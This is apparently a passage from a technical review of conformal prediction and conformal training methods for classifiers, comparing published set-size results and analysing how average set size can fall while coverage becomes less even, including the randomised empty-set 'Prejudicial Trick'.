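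One of the five classifiers was CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text and had no training on these datasets' labels. At α = 0.1, the adapter reduced its THR sets from 3.33 to 3.25 labels on ImageNet and from 4.78 to 4.36 on CIFAR-100. Jia and colleagues tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on SST-5, a dataset of sentences labeled with five levels of sentiment. Rank weighting made the sets 3.9% smaller on average over four scoring rules. CLIP and BERT are both at least five years old and tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what training for set size would do for a large language model.

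### Why ConfTr sometimes does worse than cross-entropy

ConfTr directly penalises set size, yet it produced larger sets than cross-entropy in several of these tests. Its average set size was 6.36, against 4.82 for cross-entropy, on OrganA-MNIST, and 4.10 against 3.50 on Caltech-101 with DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet, its average was 3.77 in one paper and 3.98 in the other, against 3.39 for cross-entropy in both.

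Poor tuning explains at least part of this. On Caltech-101 with DenseNet, ConfTr's average set size fell from 4.10 in the first paper to 3.13 in the second, while the cross-entropy result hardly changed, so ConfTr went from worse than cross-entropy to better. Both teams used a version of ConfTr whose loss is cross-entropy plus λ times the soft size. As λ approaches zero, this loss becomes plain cross-entropy, so a thorough search over λ should never do much worse than cross-entropy. Shi and colleagues tried no λ below 0.01. Their version also sets no target size, and it trains on probabilities instead of log-probabilities, although Stutz and colleagues had found training on probabilities unstable. These results are therefore weak evidence against ConfTr in its original form.

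Gradient noise is the best explanation for ConfTr's poor result on OrganA-MNIST. Noorani and colleagues used the same network and settings for ConfTr and VR-ConfTr, and changing only the estimate of the threshold's gradient reduced the average set size from 6.36 to 4.78. They had tuned the settings but still couldn't make ConfTr's sets smaller than cross-entropy's. Noise is a less convincing explanation for Caltech-101, because CUT also estimates quantiles from mini-batches and its sets there were less than half as large as ConfTr's.

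Stutz and colleagues attribute their small THR gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to retraining only the last layer, which kept the rest of the network from adapting to the new loss. This could limit the gains, but it doesn't explain why sets would grow. Noorani and colleagues also retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, and VR-ConfTr still reduced the average set size by 13%, although at a looser α. They trained the whole network on OrganA-MNIST, where ConfTr did badly.

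*C-Adapter* attributes the problem to lost accuracy. In its tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, raising λ steadily lowered accuracy, and the THR sets were larger than the baseline's at every λ tried. But lost accuracy can't fully explain the problem, because ConfTr lost far more accuracy on Kuzushiji-MNIST than on OrganA-MNIST, and its sets on Kuzushiji-MNIST still became slightly smaller.

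An experiment with the adapter separates these causes better. It replaced the pairwise loss with ConfTr's size loss, set to α = 0.01, and trained the same adapter on ImageNet. Accuracy couldn't change, and the features were frozen in every version. At α = 0.01, the average THR set had 33.84 labels without the adapter, 30.31 with the pairwise loss and 43.16 with the size loss. The size loss made the sets 28% larger than they were without the adapter, even though it was trained for this α. At α = 0.05, it did as well as the pairwise loss. That pattern fits a noisy threshold, since the mini-batches had only 256 examples.

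### Why percentages from different papers don't compare

The papers calculate their percentages in different ways. Stutz et al. measure reductions relative to cross-entropy training, while Shi et al. and Jia et al. measure them relative to the best earlier method. Noorani et al. mostly report how much larger the other methods' sets are than VR-ConfTr's. On OrganA-MNIST, for example, they report that ConfTr's sets are 33% larger, which means that VR-ConfTr's are 25% smaller.

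The baselines differ even more. Stutz and colleagues and Noorani and colleagues both trained linear models on MNIST with cross-entropy and built THR sets at α = 0.01, but Stutz and colleagues' sets averaged 2.23 labels and Noorani and colleagues' averaged 4.12. Noorani and colleagues suggest that their sets are larger because the architectures differ, but that can't explain the gap on MNIST if both models were linear. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy baselines average nearly the same number of labels, even though Stutz and colleagues' 2.93 is for α = 0.01 and Noorani and colleagues' 2.88 is for the much easier α = 0.1.

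CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1 allows a comparison of three papers under THR:

| Paper | Network | Cross-entropy | With the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | DenseNet | 2.59 | 2.17 |
| Jia and colleagues | DenseNet | 2.59 | 2.04 |
| *C-Adapter* | DenseNet-121 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet | 3.39 | 2.94 |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| *C-Adapter* | ResNet-101 | 1.87 | 1.76 |

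The plain cross-entropy networks in *C-Adapter* had smaller sets than the specially trained networks in the other two papers, so a stronger ordinary classifier reduced the sets more than a conformal loss did. The *C-Adapter* networks may be deeper, and they were trained on all 50,000 training images, while the others used 45,000. The stronger networks also left less room for improvement. The adapter removed 0.02 and 0.11 labels per set, while DPSM and rank weighting removed between 0.42 and 0.71. Because the methods differ too, DPSM and rank weighting would have to be tested on the stronger networks to find out how much of their advantage would remain.

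## What does minimising average set size ask a model to do?

At equal coverage, a comparison of average set size favours smaller sets. To see what this objective rewards, suppose that training works perfectly and the classifier outputs the true probability of every label for every input. Some inputs would still be ambiguous, such as a photograph too blurred for any botanist to name the species. Any uneven coverage from this classifier would come from the objective itself.

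### One price for every label

Adding a label to a set makes the set one label larger and raises its chance of containing the true label by that label's probability. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, combine the two effects in one quantity to minimise:

miss rate + λ × average set size

Here λ is the penalty for each label in the set. For a single input, this quantity equals 1 plus the sum of (λ − p_k) over the labels in the set, where p_k is the true probability of label k. Each label contributes separately, so the best set contains every label with a probability above λ and no label with a probability below it. Since λ is the same for all inputs, they all have the same cut-off.

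With a coverage target, nobody has to choose λ. One lowers a common cut-off t until average coverage reaches 1 − α. This is THR with true probabilities, and no other rule with the same coverage has a smaller average size. To prove this, compare it with any rival rule whose coverage is at least as high:

1. A label that only the threshold rule includes has a probability of at least t. A label that only the rival includes has a probability below t.
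2. Switching from the rival to the threshold rule therefore gains at least t of coverage for each label added, and loses less than t for each label removed.
3. Averaged over inputs, the change in coverage is at least t times the change in average size.
4. The rival has at least as much coverage, so the change in coverage is zero or negative. The change in average size must then be zero or negative as well.

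The argument assumes that some cut-off meets the target exactly, which can fail when many labels have the same probability. Sadinle and colleagues derive the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proves a general version of the lemma, in which each input-label pair has a benefit and a cost, and the best rule keeps the pairs with the highest benefit-to-cost ratios.

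Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) explain the connection between prediction sets and hypothesis testing in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*. Leaving a label out of a set is like rejecting a hypothesis, and leaving out the true label is a false alarm, which is allowed at rate α. The test that most often rejects a label drawn uniformly at random gives the smallest sets on average. With ten labels and an average size of 1, for instance, the sets leave out a random label 90% of the time.

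In practice, the distribution is unknown, and a procedure has to maintain coverage whatever it is. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies the smallest expected set under this stricter requirement, again by looking for the most powerful test. For THR, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average size approaches the optimum as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. A better classifier therefore produces sets closer to those of the common-threshold rule, with the same weaknesses.

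### An example with ten labels

Suppose there are ten labels and two kinds of input. On easy inputs, which make up 90% of the total, the top label has probability 0.99 and the other nine share the remaining 0.01. On hard inputs, which make up the other 10%, the top label has probability 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each.

The common-threshold rule adds labels in order of probability. The table shows what each step contributes, averaged over all inputs.

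| Labels added | Probability of each | Coverage gained | Average size added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label on easy inputs | 0.99 | 89.1 points | 0.9 |
| Top label on hard inputs | 0.19 | 1.9 points | 0.1 |
| Other nine on hard inputs | 0.09 | 8.1 points | 0.9 |
| Other nine on easy inputs | 0.001 | 0.9 points | 8.1 |

The next table shows the sets that different targets produce if the rule always includes every label at or above the threshold. Easy inputs get a singleton with 99% coverage in every row. The target in the last row is 90% coverage on each kind of input separately.

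| Target | Threshold | Labels on hard inputs | Coverage on hard inputs | Overall coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% overall | 0.99 | 0 | 0% | 89.1% | 0.9 |
| 90% overall | 0.19 | 1 | 19% | 91.0% | 1.0 |
| 95% overall | 0.09 | 10 | 100% | 99.1% | 1.9 |
| 90% on each kind | varies | 9 | 91% | 98.2% | 1.8 |

At the 90% target, every input gets a singleton, so a system that defers only when a set is empty or has more than one label would never defer. Overall, 9% of the sets miss the true label, and nine tenths of those misses are on hard inputs. The classifier correctly estimates that its top label on a hard input is right only 19% of the time, but the set still contains one label, just as it does for an easy input.

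The misses fall on hard inputs because a further label there adds only 0.09 to the chance of a hit, while the top label on an easy input adds 0.99 for the same increase in set size. Coverage on easy inputs exceeds the target by nine points, and the common-threshold rule uses this surplus to offset coverage below the target on hard inputs.

The jump from one label to ten occurs only because the nine remaining labels all have the same probability. Adding five of them would be enough to reach 95%, for an average size of 1.5. Sadinle and colleagues handle such ties by including only some of the tied pairs of inputs and labels. A trained network rarely gives exactly equal probabilities, so its sets would grow more gradually as the target rises.

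The empty sets at the 85% target are also part of the optimum. Sadinle and colleagues call the inputs that receive them the null region and describe two ways to remove it. The simpler one gives each of these inputs the label chosen by an ordinary classifier. In the example, this turns the first row of the table into the second, so the hard inputs become indistinguishable from easy ones. The other lowers the thresholds step by step until no set is empty, choosing each step to add as little as possible to the average size. Sadinle and colleagues recommend the second when finding ambiguous inputs matters. They also see a null region as a sign that a user may be able to use a stricter coverage target.

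### What conditional coverage requires instead

If coverage has to reach the target for every input, a surplus on easy inputs can't make up for a shortfall on hard ones. The smallest sets then come from a procedure that APS imitates, which adds labels for each input separately, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches the target. On a hard input, the eight most probable labels total 0.82 and the ninth brings the total to 0.91, so the set needs nine labels. Easy inputs still need only one, so the average size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

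APS returns exactly these sets when it uses the true probabilities, omits its random component and is calibrated to 90% marginal coverage. The result changes in a version described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which scores a label by the total probability of the labels ranked above it, leaving out the label's own probability. The top label then gets the same, best possible score on every input. Since top labels are right 91% of the time, they meet the 90% target on their own, and every set is again a singleton. The optimality theorem for this version excludes such cases by requiring that the top label be right less often than the coverage target.

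In *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction*, Bach (2025) attributes the difference between the two optima to the miss penalty, which is the number of extra labels worth accepting to avoid one miss. A label belongs in the set if this penalty is at least 1/p_k. At the 90% marginal target, one penalty between about 5 and 11 labels applies to every input. Nine-label sets on hard inputs require a penalty of at least 11.1. On easy inputs, any penalty from just over 1 to 900 gives the same singleton. Bach points out that a single penalty for all inputs yields only marginal coverage, and that conditional coverage requires a penalty that depends on the input.

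Bach's method learns the sets for all prices at once. The network outputs a number g_k, zero or below, for each label, and the loss for an example with true label y is

the sum of g_k over all labels + ½ × g_y²

For an input with label probabilities p_k, the expected loss is the sum of g_k + ½ p_k g_k², which is smallest at g_k = −1/p_k. The outputs therefore give the cutoff at which each label enters the set, and a second step picks a cutoff for each input to reach the desired coverage. The loss is convex in the outputs and needs no sigmoid or mini-batch threshold. In experiments on synthetic data, the method improved on methods that aim for marginal coverage. However, it approaches conditional coverage only with unlimited data, and conformal calibration afterwards guarantees only marginal coverage.

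A stricter marginal target can sometimes achieve the desired coverage on each kind of input. In the ten-label example, the sets that give 90% coverage on each kind are also the smallest with 98.2% marginal coverage. But a common threshold low enough for the hardest inputs can be too low for others. For an input with label probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, two labels are enough for 90% coverage, but a threshold of 0.09 includes all three.

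Conditional coverage can require large prediction sets on real data. Chzhen and colleagues compared controlling the miss rate on every image with controlling only the average miss rate, using a pretrained network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Aiming for a low miss rate on every image required far more than ten labels per set on average, which they consider uninformative in most cases. Controlling only the average gave much smaller sets. On MNIST, where few digits are ambiguous, even a very low miss rate on every image required fewer than two labels on average.

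The larger sets on ImageNet also exceeded the permitted miss rate for some classes, even after a correction to the network's probabilities. Chzhen and colleagues measured miss rates by class because each image has only one recorded label, which is not enough to estimate a rate for that image. Adding a safety margin brought about 90% of the classes within the limit.

Under a common threshold, set size still depends partly on difficulty. Chzhen and colleagues found that classes with higher miss rates tended to get larger sets under this rule. The ten-label example is extreme because the probability on hard inputs is spread so thinly that no second label reaches the threshold. If a hard input had two labels at 0.5 each, a threshold of 0.19 would include both.

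### Which scores minimise size, and which minimise excess

Vovk and colleagues compare ten criteria for judging prediction sets, including one that counts sets with more than one label. Two of the ten, average size and average excess, correspond to losses in conformal training. A set's excess is the number of labels it contains beyond the first, so empty sets and singletons both have an excess of zero.

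They work out which conformity scores are best for each criterion, assuming the distribution is known and the procedure breaks ties at random. Without random tie-breaking, finding the smallest sets can become a combinatorial problem with no simple formula.

The true conditional probabilities, used as the score, minimise average set size at every α. Any other score that does so must rank all input-label pairs in the same order, though it may break ties between pairs with equal probabilities. The same holds for the average number of wrong labels per set, which is average size minus coverage.

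Vovk and colleagues compare such criteria to proper scoring rules, which are losses, such as cross-entropy, that a forecaster minimises by reporting the true probabilities. At the optimum, then, a model cannot reduce average set size by distorting its probabilities. The 19% coverage on hard inputs in the ten-label example results from accurate probabilities and a common threshold.

ConfTr trains at a single α, which is less demanding. The hard set size then depends only on which side of the threshold each label falls. If two labels with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are both in the set, swapping their scores leaves the set unchanged, but the top label is then right 40% of the time instead of 60%. This may be one reason for Stutz and colleagues' observation that training for size can lower accuracy.

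For average excess, the true probabilities are no longer optimal when there are more than two classes. The best score, again for a known distribution, is

- p_k, if k is the top label for that input
- p_k − 1, for every other label

Top labels have positive scores, and all other labels have scores of zero or below. As α rises, the sets therefore lose all the other labels, starting with the least probable, before any input loses its top label. If two labels tie for the top, the rule picks one arbitrarily.

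In the ten-label example, this order is the same as the order by probability, because even the top label on a hard input is more probable than any label that isn't a top label. The two orders differ when one input's second label is more probable than another input's top label. Suppose there are nine labels, α = 0.1 and three kinds of input:

| Inputs | Share | Label probabilities | Set with the smallest average size | Set with the smallest average excess |
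|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | 1.0 | top label | top label |
| Ambiguous | 5% | 0.6, 0.4 | both labels | top label |
| Hard | 10% | 0.2, then eight at 0.1 | empty | top label |
| **Average size** | | | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Average excess** | | | 0.05 | 0 |

Both rules have exactly 90% coverage. Dropping the second label on ambiguous inputs and dropping the top label on hard inputs each lower coverage by two points, since 5% × 0.4 = 10% × 0.2. Dropping the label on hard inputs removes twice as many labels, so it reduces average size more. But only dropping the label on ambiguous inputs reduces the excess, because a hard input with one label has no excess. Minimising excess therefore discards a label that is right 40% of the time and keeps one that is right 20% of the time.

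This conflict can't arise with two classes, because the top label always has a probability of at least 0.5 and the second label at most 0.5. Ranking by true probability therefore puts every top label ahead of every second label.

Vovk and colleagues object that criteria like average excess encourage "strategic behaviour", such as ignoring differences among the less likely labels. They avoid calling these criteria improper because some may still turn out to be useful. In their tests on handwritten digits, the choice of criterion also affected which of two nearest-neighbour scores did better. One score estimated each label's probability, and the other treated all labels below the top one alike. Except with very few neighbours, the first did better on a criterion based on the number of wrong labels, while the second did better on one based on how often sets contained more than one label. A third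 score, based on ratios of distances, did best on both criteria.

### The first label is free

ConfTr's size loss with a target size of κ = 1 is a smooth version of average excess. Stutz and colleagues made this the default so as not to penalise singletons. With κ = 0, the loss is a smooth version of average size. The two settings differ only in the price of the first label:

| Change to a set | Cost with κ = 0 | Cost with κ = 1 |
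|---|---|---|
| From no labels to one | 1 | 0 |
| From one label to two | 1 | 1 |
| From nine labels to ten | 1 | 1 |

When κ = 1, giving a hard input an empty set instead of a single label therefore doesn't reduce the excess. At the 85% target in the ten-label example, using empty sets for hard inputs reduces the average size from 1.0 to 0.9, but the excess is zero either way. Keeping the top label adds 1.9 points of coverage without increasing the excess. When two rules have the same excess, Vovk and colleagues prefer the one with more empty sets, because an empty set can serve as a warning that an input is unusual. ConfTr's size loss is the same for both rules, and its optional classification loss favours including the label.

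Setting κ = 1 does not protect hard inputs at the 90% target. Every set is a singleton, so the excess is already at its minimum of zero, even though hard inputs have only 19% coverage. Raising their coverage to 91% would take eight more labels on each hard input and increase the average excess to 0.8.

The smooth loss isn't zero at this point. With log-probabilities and a temperature of T = 1, the inclusion value of a label is p/(p + τ), where τ = 0.19. On a hard input, the top label has an inclusion value of 0.50 and the other nine have 0.32 each. The soft size is 3.4, so the input adds 2.4 to the loss. Easy inputs have a soft size of 0.9 and add nothing, so all of the remaining loss comes from hard inputs.

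A network could reduce this loss by learning to use clues it had overlooked in the inputs, which could also make its top labels more accurate. Here no such clues exist, because the probabilities are already the true ones, but the network can still reduce the loss by becoming overconfident. Suppose it raises the top label's probability on every hard input from 0.19 to 0.90 and splits the remaining 0.10 equally among the other labels. The threshold then rises to 0.90, the soft size on hard inputs falls to 0.6, and the size loss falls to zero. The hard sets remain the same singletons, and their coverage on hard inputs is still 19%.

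Cross-entropy would penalise this overconfidence, because the top label on a hard input is usually wrong. ConfTr's classification loss also penalises it, because the higher threshold lowers the inclusion values of true labels. In this example, the average classification loss rises from 0.22 to 0.52, while the average size loss falls from 0.24 to zero. The overconfident network therefore has the lower combined loss when the weight λ on the size loss exceeds about 1.3.

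## Can average size improve while the sets become less useful?

Yes. Gaming coverage means lowering average set size at the required marginal coverage in a way that makes the sets less useful. The term implies no intent, because a loss can reward this without anyone wanting it. There are four ways it might happen, and recalibration stops only one of them:

| What happens | Does recalibration stop it? |
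|---|---|
| Training exploits the simulated threshold or the soft size | Yes, because the gain doesn't show up in the hard sets |
| Misses move onto hard inputs or rare classes | No, because it restores only average coverage |
| Some inputs get empty sets | No, and it can even create them |
| The method switches at random between empty sets and larger ones | No, because coverage still averages out to the target |

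### Gains that exist only during training

The overconfident network in the ten-label example cut its size loss to zero without changing any hard set. With a fixed threshold, a network can also cut the loss by lowering every score. Recalibration removes both gains, so they don't appear in the reported set sizes.

Recalibration doesn't repair a badly trained network, but it does reveal the problem in the average set size. Marani and colleagues trained ConfTr for α = 0.01 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had far fewer training images than others. After recalibration at α = 0.01, the THR sets averaged 20.34 labels, compared with 16.93 for cross-entropy. At α = 0.1, ConfTr's sets were slightly smaller, averaging 7.84 labels compared with 8.30. A noisy mini-batch threshold or an exploited soft loss could equally well explain the poor result at α = 0.01.

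Marginal coverage also holds whatever the training loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how far coverage can fall short by chance in one calibration sample, and even that limit is the same for any score function fixed before calibration.

Stutz and colleagues searched a grid of up to 792 combinations of settings for ConfTr on most datasets and kept the one with the smallest hard sets over three random splits into calibration and test data. The final results seem to come from new splits of the same examples, which would make the sets look slightly smaller than they would be on fresh data. The effect is probably minor, since most of these datasets had about 15,000 or more calibration and test examples.

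### Two ways to shrink the average

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that a new training loss reduces the average set from 1.4 labels to 1.1. Two quite different changes could produce this result:

| | Labels, easy inputs | Coverage, easy inputs | Labels, hard inputs | Coverage, hard inputs | Average size | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 90% | 5.0 | 90% | 1.4 | 90% |
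| Better ranking | 1.0 | 90% | 2.0 | 90% | 1.1 | 90% |
| Moved misses | 1.1 | 95% | 1.1 | 45% | 1.1 | 90% |

Average set size can fall because the network ranks labels better or because misses move from easy inputs to hard ones. Better ranking is a real improvement because the network puts fewer wrong labels above the true one, so hard inputs need fewer labels for the same coverage. When misses move, the sets for more than half of the hard inputs omit the true label, and extra coverage on easy inputs makes up for it in the average. Recalibration permits both, and the two usual metrics, marginal coverage and average set size, don't distinguish them. Misses can move this way because, even with perfect probabilities, the rule that minimizes average set size at a given marginal coverage may leave hard inputs with low coverage.

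Measuring coverage by class is one way to check whether misses have moved. The usual summary is the class coverage gap, which *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) defines as the absolute difference between each class's coverage and the target, averaged over the classes. Marani and colleagues report this gap along with set size for several training losses. The table gives some of their results for THR at α = 0.1, with set size first and the gap in percentage points second. 20 Newsgroups is a collection of online posts on 20 topics, and "long-tailed" means that some classes had far fewer training images than others.

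| Dataset | Cross-entropy | ConfTr | DPSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.31 / 5.67 | 2.89 / 5.08 | 2.69 / 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.41 / 5.56 | 4.76 / 5.65 | 2.81 / 3.69 |
| ImageNet | 5.87 / 6.87 | 5.45 / 6.41 | 5.00 / 6.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.27 / 7.75 | 4.34 / 7.27 | 3.61 / 5.92 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 8.30 / 6.90 | 7.84 / 6.31 | 4.21 / 4.91 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 9.25 / 5.32 | 6.60 / 5.64 | 5.78 / 4.71 |

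Smaller sets usually came with more even coverage. Marani and colleagues tested nine datasets with both THR and APS, for 18 comparisons in total. ConfTr produced smaller sets than cross-entropy in 14 of them, and the class coverage gap narrowed in 13 of those 14. DPSM narrowed the gap in all 18. This pattern fits the explanation that the classifiers ranked labels better much more than the explanation that misses moved from some classes to others.

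There are exceptions. On long-tailed ImageNet with THR, ConfTr cut the average set size by 29%, but the gap widened from 5.32 to 5.64 points. The clearest exception is on ordinary ImageNet with APS, where CUT, the method that discourages overconfidence, reduced the average set size from 7.21 to 5.89 labels while the gap grew from 6.54 to 7.70 points.

The baselines in these experiments were weak, so some of the improvement may come from fixing problems that a better classifier wouldn't have. On MNIST, the cross-entropy sets averaged 2.96 labels at α = 0.1. Stutz and colleagues' linear model averaged only 2.23 at the much stricter α = 0.01.

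The long-tailed tests also leave out the riskiest situation, where a class is rare in both the training and calibration data. Marani and colleagues removed images only from the training data, so classes that were rare in training kept their full share of the calibration data. In a clinic, a rare disease would be rare in both. If it made up 1% of cases, prediction sets that omitted it every time it was the correct diagnosis would lower marginal coverage by only one percentage point.

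### What the class gap leaves out

An average over classes can hide a few classes with very low coverage. Suppose a dataset has 100 equally common classes and a 90% coverage target. If half of the classes have 95% coverage and half have 85%, the average gap between class coverage and the target is 5 points. If 95 classes have 92.6% coverage and the other five have 40%, marginal coverage is still 90% and the average gap is still 5 points.

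Even when every class keeps 90% coverage, misses can move from the clear photographs in a class to the blurred ones. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, found that miss rates vary with the classifier's confidence and with how far the classifier departs from the best possible one. They consider coverage most important where a classifier is confident and wrong, which can happen in any class.

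Size-stratified coverage groups inputs by the size of their prediction sets and computes the coverage of each group. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) used it on ImageNet to examine RAPS, a version of APS that penalises labels beyond a certain rank. A strong penalty made the sets smaller but moved the coverage of the larger sets further from the target. Although RAPS changes the scoring rule rather than the training, this result shows that average size can improve while coverage becomes less even.

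Size-stratified coverage fails as a diagnostic when all sets have the same size. In the ten-label example with a 90% target, every set was a singleton, so it would put all inputs in one group with 91% coverage and would not show that hard inputs had only 19%. A loss that pushes most sets towards one label therefore also makes this check less informative.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on set size or on groups chosen in advance. They call it the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. It relies on a second classifier that looks for places where the sets fail:

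1. For each test example, record a 1 if the set contains the true label and a 0 if it doesn't.
2. Train the second classifier to predict this result from the input, using cross-validation so that it never scores an example it was trained on.
3. If its prediction for an example is above the coverage target, take the recorded result minus the target. If its prediction is below, take the target minus the recorded result.
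4. Average these values over all examples.

If coverage is the same everywhere, no classifier can make this average positive except by chance. Otherwise, the average estimates how far coverage typically is from the target. A classifier that could perfectly separate easy from hard inputs in the ten-label example would give

0.9 × (0.99 − 0.90) + 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.19) = 0.152

or about 15 points, of which 8 are overcoverage on easy inputs and 7 are undercoverage on hard ones. A weaker classifier gives a lower value on average, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

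Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on simulated data with eight input features, only one of which affected how variable the outcome was. One method gave every input an interval of the same width, so its true coverage differed from the 90% target by 9.8 points on average. With 1,500 test examples, the ERT estimate of this error was 9.1 points. A coverage gap computed over clusters of similar inputs was 1.6 points, barely above the 1.4 points for ideal intervals. Worst-slab coverage, another common diagnostic, searches for the slice of inputs with the lowest coverage. It was 74% for the same-width intervals, but it was also only 79% for the ideal ones, whose true coverage was 90% everywhere.

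In their benchmark of methods that predict numbers, Braun and colleagues also found that methods with more even coverage often produced larger prediction sets. Ranking methods by average size can therefore favour those with uneven coverage. For conformal training, the figures from Marani and colleagues show how even coverage is between classes, but not between easy and hard inputs within a class.

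### Training can move uncertainty on purpose

Stutz and colleagues showed that they could use a training loss to redistribute uncertainty among classes. They multiplied the size loss by 10 for one true class at a time. On CIFAR-10, this made the sets for many classes at least 20% smaller, including those for "cat", one of the hardest classes. On CIFAR-100, they did the same for groups of five related classes, and the sets for some groups shrank by more than 30%. The method worked for both easy and hard classes. The overall average set size usually rose, so other classes must have received larger sets.

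Stutz and colleagues' penalty on natural labels in the sets for human-made things on CIFAR-100 had worse side effects. Fewer of those sets contained a natural label, but 70.26% of the sets for natural things contained a human-made one. When they instead penalized human-made labels in the sets for natural things, that figure was only 17.56%, but 45.37% of the sets for human-made things contained a natural label, more than with no penalty. The average set had 10.44 labels without a penalty, 16.50 with the first penalty and 11.35 with the second.

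Coverage of individual classes can also change. On a dataset of white wines labelled good or bad, Stutz and colleagues changed the loss weights to raise coverage of bad wines, the less common class. Marginal coverage is still guaranteed in all these cases, so measuring it does not reveal these changes. Adjusting the loss in this way can be useful, since a hospital may want larger sets for dangerous diseases and smaller ones for harmless conditions.

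ConfTr doesn't necessarily move uncertainty between classes by default. Stutz and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without any special weights. The sets became smaller overall, but how they varied in size across classes stayed about the same. However, this comparison covers only set sizes, and two models with similar sizes in each class can still miss different inputs.

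### Empty sets and learned coverage levels

Recalibration can create empty sets, as it did with DPSM on Caltech-101, but at 90% coverage it also limits them to 10% of all sets. Empty sets therefore lower the average size by at most 0.1 compared with singletons. This reduction matters when the average is 0.90 but is negligible when it is 61.

Empty THR sets can also serve as warnings, so they are a problem mainly when someone reads a low average set size as a sign of precision, or when the system replaces an empty set with its top label and acts on it.

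The incentive to give up coverage is much stronger when the coverage level is learned. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) train a small network to choose a miscoverage rate α̃ for each input. For example, a doctor might prefer three possible diagnoses at 98% coverage to seven at 99%. Ordinary conformal prediction requires the rate to be fixed before seeing the data, so they build the sets differently. They divide each candidate label's cross-entropy, −log p, by the average cross-entropy of that label and the calibration examples' true labels, and include the label if this ratio is below 1/α̃. For the true label the ratio averages 1, so the chance that it reaches 1/α̃ is at most α̃ when α̃ is fixed.

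Training this network to minimise set size alone leads to a coverage level of zero, because a higher α̃ never makes a set larger. Gauthier and colleagues therefore minimise

average soft set size + λ × average α̃

Raising α̃ by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.5 labels per set on average when λ = 50, or at least 0.05 when λ = 5.

The coverage guarantee can't replace this penalty. When α̃ depends on the data, the guarantee is that the miss rate divided by α̃ is at most 1 on average. If α̃ is 1 for every input, this holds even if every set misses the true label. ConfTr doesn't need such a penalty because α is fixed in advance and recalibration enforces it.

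The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 calibration examples. At λ = 50, the learned rates gave sets of 1.63 labels on average, compared with 1.92 for the same construction with α fixed at the average of the learned rates. Ordinary conformal prediction at that fixed α gave sets of 1.18 labels on average. At λ = 5, the average for ordinary conformal prediction was 0.96, so at least 4% of its sets were empty.

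### The Prejudicial Trick

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that random empty sets can reduce the average set size without any better knowledge of the inputs. It illustrates this with two doctors who estimate how long patients take to recover. In past data, 60% recovered within four years and 80% within five.

- Alice tells every patient "zero to four years".
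- Bob tells three quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "zero to five years". He tells the rest that they will recover immediately.

Alice's and Bob's intervals are each right for 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 80% = 60%). But Bob's average length is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, and Alice's is 4. By the two usual metrics, coverage and average length, Bob is the better doctor, even though a quarter of his patients get a useless answer and the same patient could get a different answer the next day.

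Min and colleagues call the general method the Prejudicial Trick. It works with any conformal method:

1. Choose a probability p between 1 − α and 1.
2. For each new input, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is above p, return an empty set. For a numerical prediction, return an interval of zero length.
4. Otherwise, return the set that the original method gives at the stricter coverage level (1 − α)/p.

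Overall coverage is p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α, so the guarantee still holds. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.96, 4% of inputs get an empty set and the others get sets with 93.75% coverage.

Min and colleagues tested this on simulated data with outcomes in two bands, one well above a straight line and one well below it. The model assumes a single band around the line, so its intervals must span the space between the two bands. At α = 0.1 and p = 0.96, the trick shortened the average interval from 22.894 to 22.614, while coverage went from 90.6% to 90.9%. The stricter coverage level made each remaining interval about 0.66 longer, but the zero-length intervals lowered the average by about 0.94. The net reduction is only 1.2%, about as large as the reported uncertainty. At α = 0.2 the reduction was clearer, from 21.886 to 21.255.

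### When the trick works

Let G(u) be the average set size of the original method at coverage u. The trick gives a smaller average if some stricter level u has

G(u)/u < G(1 − α)/(1 − α)

In other words, the stricter sets must use fewer labels, or less length, per unit of coverage. Bob's intervals use 5/0.8 = 6.25 years per unit of coverage, and Alice's use 4/0.6 = 6.67. The condition holds when the sets are large and a little more coverage adds little to their size. Min and colleagues say a common cause is a misspecified model, whose errors can force every interval to be wide. But when the model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the trick makes the average interval longer for every α and p.

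If a classifier's probabilities are perfect and its THR sets meet the coverage target exactly, the trick can't reduce their average size, because no other rule with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average.

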